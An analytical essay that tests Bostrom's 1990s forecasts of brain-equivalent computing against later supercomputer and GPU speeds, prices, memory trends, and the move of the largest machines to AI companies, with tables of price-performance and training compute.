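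Nvidia has sacrificed 64-bit speed, which peaked with its H100 chip in 2022 and has fallen since. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in that format because the two companies chose to use chip area differently. Bostrom didn't specify what kind of "operations" he meant, so his forecast could be compared with either the 16-bit trend or the 64-bit one.

GPUs' main memory improved much more slowly than their processing speed. Its capacity doubled every 3.29 years, and its bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write data, doubled every 3.41 years. The number of 16-bit operations a GPU can do for each byte it moves rose by about 32.5% a year, or roughly 160-fold from 2007 to 2025. Programs limited by memory bandwidth, like the HPCG benchmark, therefore gain only a small part of the increase in peak speed.

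LineShine's designers dealt with the shortage of capacity by using two kinds of memory. Besides the fast memory inside the processor packages, Dongarra counts 256 GB of ordinary memory per processor, which brings the total to about 1.3×10^16 bytes. This is one byte for every 170 FLOP/s, still far from Bostrom's one-to-one ratio, but enough to give each of his 5×10^14 synapses 26 bytes.

### The routes Bostrom proposed

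Computing power kept growing mainly through parallelism. Bostrom argued that because the brain is highly parallel, it would be enough to produce "a great number of moderately fast processors" and connect them. He expected them to be connected inside one box or over a fast local network. Supercomputer builders did both, and chip designers also put hundreds of cores into a single processor.

Adding processors helps some programs more than others, because the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If that part is 1% of the work, even an unlimited number of processors can make the program only a hundred times faster. Bostrom assumed that brain simulations would be easy to divide, and a simulation on LineShine supports that assumption. Dongarra describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that ran on 18,432 of the machine's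 nodes. The simulation kept 91% of its efficiency when the developers enlarged the model in step with the number of nodes, and 94% when they spread a model of fixed size over more nodes.

The simulation ran at 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, however, only about 1% of the 64-bit peak of the nodes it used. The work divided well between processors but left most of their arithmetic circuits idle, much as HPCG does. Dongarra does not say how fast the simulation ran compared with a living brain, so it is not evidence that LineShine can simulate a brain in real time.

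Bostrom's other proposals were about making chips:

- **Finer printing.** He suggested extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), X-rays or electron beams for printing circuits smaller than visible or ordinary ultraviolet light could. Manufacturers stretched the older optical methods much further than he expected, and EUV entered mass production only around 2019. Summit had by then already passed the upper threshold without it.
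- **Larger wafers.** The 300 mm wafers he mentioned became standard during the 2000s. They made chips cheaper, since one wafer holds more of them, but did not make each chip faster.
- **Much bigger chips.** Bostrom thought these would be possible if the hardware could tolerate errors. One company, Cerebras, does make a processor out of a whole wafer, with spare cores to replace defective ones. Most manufacturers went the other way. Nvidia's chips had almost reached the largest area that the printing equipment can expose at once, so in 2024 the company began joining separate pieces of silicon into one GPU. Smaller pieces are also less likely to contain a defect.
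- **Stacked chips.** In October 1998 Bostrom was enthusiastic about a method of stacking chips directly on top of one another, which allows many more connections between them. He imagined cubes of neural-network hardware. The technique became important in memory instead. Nvidia's first GPUs with stacked memory, in 2016, had more than twice the bandwidth of its previous generation, and LineShine uses stacked memory too.
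- **New materials.** Gallium arsenide found uses in radio equipment and lasers, but silicon remained the material for processors.

Bostrom also considered borrowing computers over the Internet. A project of the time hoped to get 10 trillion operations per second from a hundred thousand volunteers who would install a screen saver, or 100 million from each. The description fits SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers from 1999 to 2020 to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. Folding@home, a similar project that simulates proteins, attracted so many volunteers during the coronavirus pandemic that its combined speed passed 10^18 operations per second in spring 2020. The supercomputer Frontier reached that speed on the TOP500 list two years later, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because Folding@home's was a sum of estimates for separate computers and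 not a result on the Linpack benchmark.

Bostrom did not count volunteers' computers when estimating his dates, but he thought better connections might one day allow huge brain simulations over the Internet. This was probably too optimistic. SETI@home and Folding@home sent out pieces of work that each computer could finish on its own, but simulated neurons have to exchange signals constantly. Optical fibre carries more data than older cables, but light takes a millisecond to travel about 200 kilometres through it. A real-time simulation with Bostrom's steps of one to ten milliseconds would spend much or all of each step waiting for distant computers. A message between neighbouring points in LineShine's network takes about one microsecond.

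### Did Moore's law fail?

Single-core speed stopped doubling every eighteen months in about 2003, and the Berkeley report lists that doubling among the old conventional wisdom that no longer holds. A critic could fairly say that the law behind the forecast failed before hardware passed the first threshold, and that the dates were right for some other reason.

Bostrom had already allowed for a stall in clock speeds by restating Moore's law as growth in computing power per dollar. He did so before the stall, so he did not invent the definition to rescue a failed prediction. He also forecast dates for whole machines, and a brain simulation can use a machine with millions of cores.

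I think the reply succeeds in defending the forecast but not the evidence for its growth rates.

Bostrom took his doubling times from processor speeds and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep growing at the same pace. But according to Thompson, the performance per dollar of ordinary processors grew 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 and only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The redefined law could therefore hold only if GPUs and other highly parallel chips made up the shortfall in performance per dollar as well as in speed.

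## What did this computing power cost, and when did AI researchers get it?

By 2018, about $100 million in 2000 dollars bought a supercomputer with a peak speed above 10^17 FLOP/s. AI researchers could get hardware at the lower threshold less than ten years after Blue Gene/L, and at the upper threshold two to five years after Summit. Neither delay was longer than Bostrom allowed for. Since 2024 the largest machines have belonged to AI companies, mainly because these companies spend far more than governments.

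### What $100 million bought

Bostrom mentions two computers that the US government had ordered. The first, ordered by December 1997 for nuclear weapons work, was a 3 Tops machine costing $94 million. The second, ordered by October 1998 and due in 2000, was a 10 Tops machine costing $85 million. Both prices are close to the $100 million he later proposed as a yardstick, so they make good starting points.

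For later machines, The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* gives Roadrunner's price as $140 million in 2023 dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Summit at about $200 million and Frontier at $600 million in 2025 dollars. The table converts all prices to 2000 dollars using US consumer prices, which rose about 85% between 2000 and the start of 2025.

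| Machine | Year | Price (2000 dollars) | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Speed per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Tops order | 1997 | $101 million | 3×10^12 | 3.0×10^12 |
| 10 Tops order | 2000 | $90 million | 1×10^13 | 1.1×10^13 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | $79 million | 1.38×10^15 | 1.7×10^15 |
| Summit | 2018 | $108 million | 1.88×10^17 | 1.7×10^17 |
| Frontier | 2022 | $325 million | 1.69×10^18 | 5.2×10^17 |

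Between 2000 and 2018, price-performance doubled about every 15.5 months, within Bostrom's range of 12 to 18 months. It doubled every 13 months up to Roadrunner, every 18 months from Roadrunner to Summit, and only every 30 months from Summit to Frontier.

If $100 million bought 3 Tops at the end of 1997, Bostrom's two doubling times imply that it would buy 10^14 ops between the end of 2002 and mid-2005, and 10^17 ops between the end of 2012 and mid-2020. Interpolating between the machines in the table puts the actual dates at about the start of 2004 and the start of 2017. Both are within the forecast ranges, so his method also works with the definition of Moore's law that he preferred.

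Summit's price is uncertain. *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too*, a 2018 article in The Next Platform, estimated about $1,000 per teraflops for a machine of 207,000 teraflops, or $207 million in 2018 dollars. That is about 30% more than the other figure after adjusting for inflation. Summit shared a contract with a sister machine, and The Next Platform used its own judgement to split the total between them. At the higher price, the doubling time is 16 months instead of 15.5, and $100 million still buys more than 10^17 flops at peak, but only 8.6×10^16 sustained.

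Either price was a bargain. The budget had been fixed four years earlier, and the prices of memory and GPUs had since risen. The Next Platform also notes that manufacturers break even on such machines at best, and that no ordinary company gets deals as good. (Frontier's price is disputed too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has listed it at $200 million, but The Next Platform reports that the government exceeded its original budget by 20%, which fits $600 million much better.)

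Before 2018, nearly all of the growth in record speed came from cheaper computing, though budgets for record machines also rose. ASCI Red cost $72 million in 2023 dollars, according to The Next Platform, compared with $190 million to $250 million for Summit. That increase accounts for fewer than two of the 16.5 doublings in record speed between the two machines.

### Why other price series differ

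Studies of price-performance disagree widely, with doubling times from about 14 months to almost five years.

| Source | Period | What was priced | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table above | 2000 to 2018 | whole supercomputers, 64-bit | 15.5 |
| AI Impacts | about 1990 to 2015 | computers of many kinds | 14 |
| AI Impacts | 2011 to 2017 | single GPUs, 32-bit | 36 to 58 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007 to 2025 | single Nvidia GPUs, 16-bit | 24 |
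| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007 to 2025 | single Nvidia GPUs, 32-bit | 31 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | whole AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 30 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | AI chips sold, several formats | 21 |

The fastest rate comes from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compared four historical datasets and found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century. In one of the four, from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, instructions per second per dollar had most recently grown tenfold every 3.5 years, but floating-point operations per second per dollar had grown tenfold only every 7.7 years over the long run.

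AI Impacts found that from 2011 to 2017, computing power per dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Applying that rate to Roadrunner's price would have led to a forecast that $100 million would first buy 10^17 FLOP/s between 2026 and 2036, at least eight years later than it actually did.

Part of the difference arises because some figures cover only chips and others cover whole machines. A supercomputer's price includes its network, memory and often storage, and its builders can switch to a different type of chip. Summit gained from the move to GPUs, but a series that contains only GPUs leaves that gain out. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, combined ordinary processors, GPUs and cloud services and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, with the decline slowing only from the mid-2010s.

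Number formats affect price estimates just as much. In 2017, AI Impacts found that the cheapest of the top supercomputers, TaihuLight, cost $2.94 per billion operations per second on Linpack, about a hundred times as much as some GPUs at peak speed, and could not explain why. Most of the gap is probably due to precision, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers while the GPU figures were for 32 bits, and some of those GPUs were up to 32 times slower at 64 bits. Number formats also affect growth rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar rose 40.8% a year at 16 bits but only 4.9% a year at 64 bits on Nvidia chips with few 64-bit units. The AI Impacts series missed the largest jump because it ended in 2017, just as Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits.

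The studies also use different prices. AI Impacts and Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust theirs for inflation, which makes progress look about two or three percentage points a year slower. Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid, such as $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and weighted each chip by spending. It also multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so that halving the precision does not by itself count as progress.

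Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved by 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. This is faster than the rate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024), which Epoch AI also published. But the 49% estimate covers only three years, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

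The Next Platform expects $200 million to buy much less ordinary 64-bit speed in upcoming supercomputers than it did in El Capitan, partly because demand from AI companies has raised GPU prices.

### What extra money can do

Bostrom thought that "even massive extra funding" would bring only a very modest gain in the short term. His prices support this for 1997. At $31 million per Tops, a machine at the lower threshold would have cost $3.1 billion, and one at the upper threshold $3.1 trillion. Spending ten times as much would buy at most ten times the speed, or 3.3 doublings, which would come anyway in three to five years under Moore's law.

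AI companies have since spent much more on hardware. Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest when they started up. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so speed per dollar improved by only about 32% a year. Higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

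The contrast between Summit and Colossus is even greater. Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI had built by March 2025, ran at 1.98×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. It was 57 times as fast as Summit and, at about $7 billion, cost 35 times as much. (One of the study's footnotes gives Summit's speed as 3.5×10^19 FLOP/s, but the exponent should be 18. Summit had 27,648 V100 chips, each with a peak of 1.25×10^14, which makes 3.46×10^18.)

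A budget 35 times as large buys five doublings of computing power, as many as Moore's law would bring in five to eight years at Bostrom's rates. He was right that money alone could not close the gap in 1997, when hardware was 16 doublings short of the upper threshold. But his forecast extrapolated improvements in technology, and since 2019 growth in spending has mattered more.

### From supercomputing centres to AI companies

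Companies' share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but gaps in coverage can't easily explain so large a shift. El Capitan, the largest public machine, had 22% of the 16-bit speed of xAI's Colossus.

The lead has since grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s, or about 135 times LineShine's peak in the same format. Pilz and colleagues' trend implied only 500,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026.

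The November list of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking included 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report on the list, cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

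### How long AI researchers waited

Bostrom had good reason to expect a delay of up to ten years. He quotes Moravec's account of how AI budgets shrank, with researchers going from $10 million computers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper about as fast as budgets fell, so AI programs ran at roughly a million instructions per second for decades.

| Year | Hardware | Number format | Speed (FLOP/s) | Compared with threshold |
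|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | two gaming GPUs | 32-bit peak | 3×10^12 | 3% of lower |
| 2017 | one V100 chip | 16-bit peak | 1.25×10^14 | 1.25 times lower |
| 2020 | GPT-3 cluster, 10,000 V100s | 16-bit peak | 1.25×10^18 | 12.5 times upper |
| 2020 | the same cluster | 64-bit peak | about 7×10^16 | 70% of upper |
| 2023 | Microsoft's Eagle | 64-bit sustained | 5.6×10^17 | 5.6 times upper |

The two gaming GPUs were used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. They provided a small fraction of the lower threshold of 10^14 FLOP/s, but a laboratory could have reached that threshold in 2012, seven years after Blue Gene/L did. The best data-centre GPUs of that year peaked at about 4×10^12 FLOP/s at 32 bits, so 25 of them would have been enough, or about 75 at 64 bits. By 2017, a single chip was enough at 16 bits, and about fifteen were enough at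 64 bits.

AI researchers had a shorter wait for the upper threshold. Microsoft built a cluster for OpenAI, which used it to train the language model GPT-3. At 16-bit precision, the cluster was far above 10^17 FLOP/s only two years after Summit. At 64-bit precision it fell just short, but by 2023 Microsoft had Eagle, whose Linpack speed Pilz and colleagues compare with Fugaku's. Eagle exceeded even the unrounded threshold, five years after Summit and three after Fugaku. Bostrom had said that the wait could be shorter if funding agencies came to appreciate AI's potential, but most of the money came from companies.

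Moravec's own forecast, that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in the 2020s, also looks close. He put the brain at 10^14 operations per second, about a tenth of an H100's 16-bit speed. A tenth of an H100 cost about $2,600 at 2025 prices, while his $1,000 is about $2,000 after inflation. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's newer GB300 at 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. These prices are for the chips alone, not the rest of the computer.

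### Running a brain and training one

Both thresholds are for running a brain-like system in real time and exclude the computing needed to train it. Bostrom suggested that machines could learn "in the same way a child does", through contact with people and objects, but a machine exactly at the threshold would learn no faster than a child. Over thirty years, or about 9.5×10^8 seconds, a machine running at 10^17 ops would perform about 10^26 operations, and one at the lower threshold would perform about 10^23.

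Few developers would wait thirty years. Doing the same work in 100 days requires a machine 110 times as fast, which is 6.8 more doublings, or about seven to ten years at Bostrom's rates. Training runs also use only part of a machine's peak speed. If they use 40%, as Pilz and colleagues assume, 10^26 operations at 16 bits would have taken Summit more than two years and the GPT-3 cluster about six. The Meta cluster that was the fastest in their data in June 2024 would have needed about four months, and Colossus two weeks, while Colossus 2 would need about two days.

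Training runs have now reached these totals. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary compilation, puts GPT-3 at about 3×10^23 operations, three times the total for the lower threshold, and GPT-4o at about 3.8×10^25 in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Growth of that size from GPT-3 would put the largest recent runs at 3×10^27 operations. This may be too high, because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, but even a tenth of it would be three times the thirty-year total for the upper threshold. At fivefold growth a year, GPT-4o's successors would have passed 10^26 operations in about 2025, seven years after Summit reached 10^17 operations per second.
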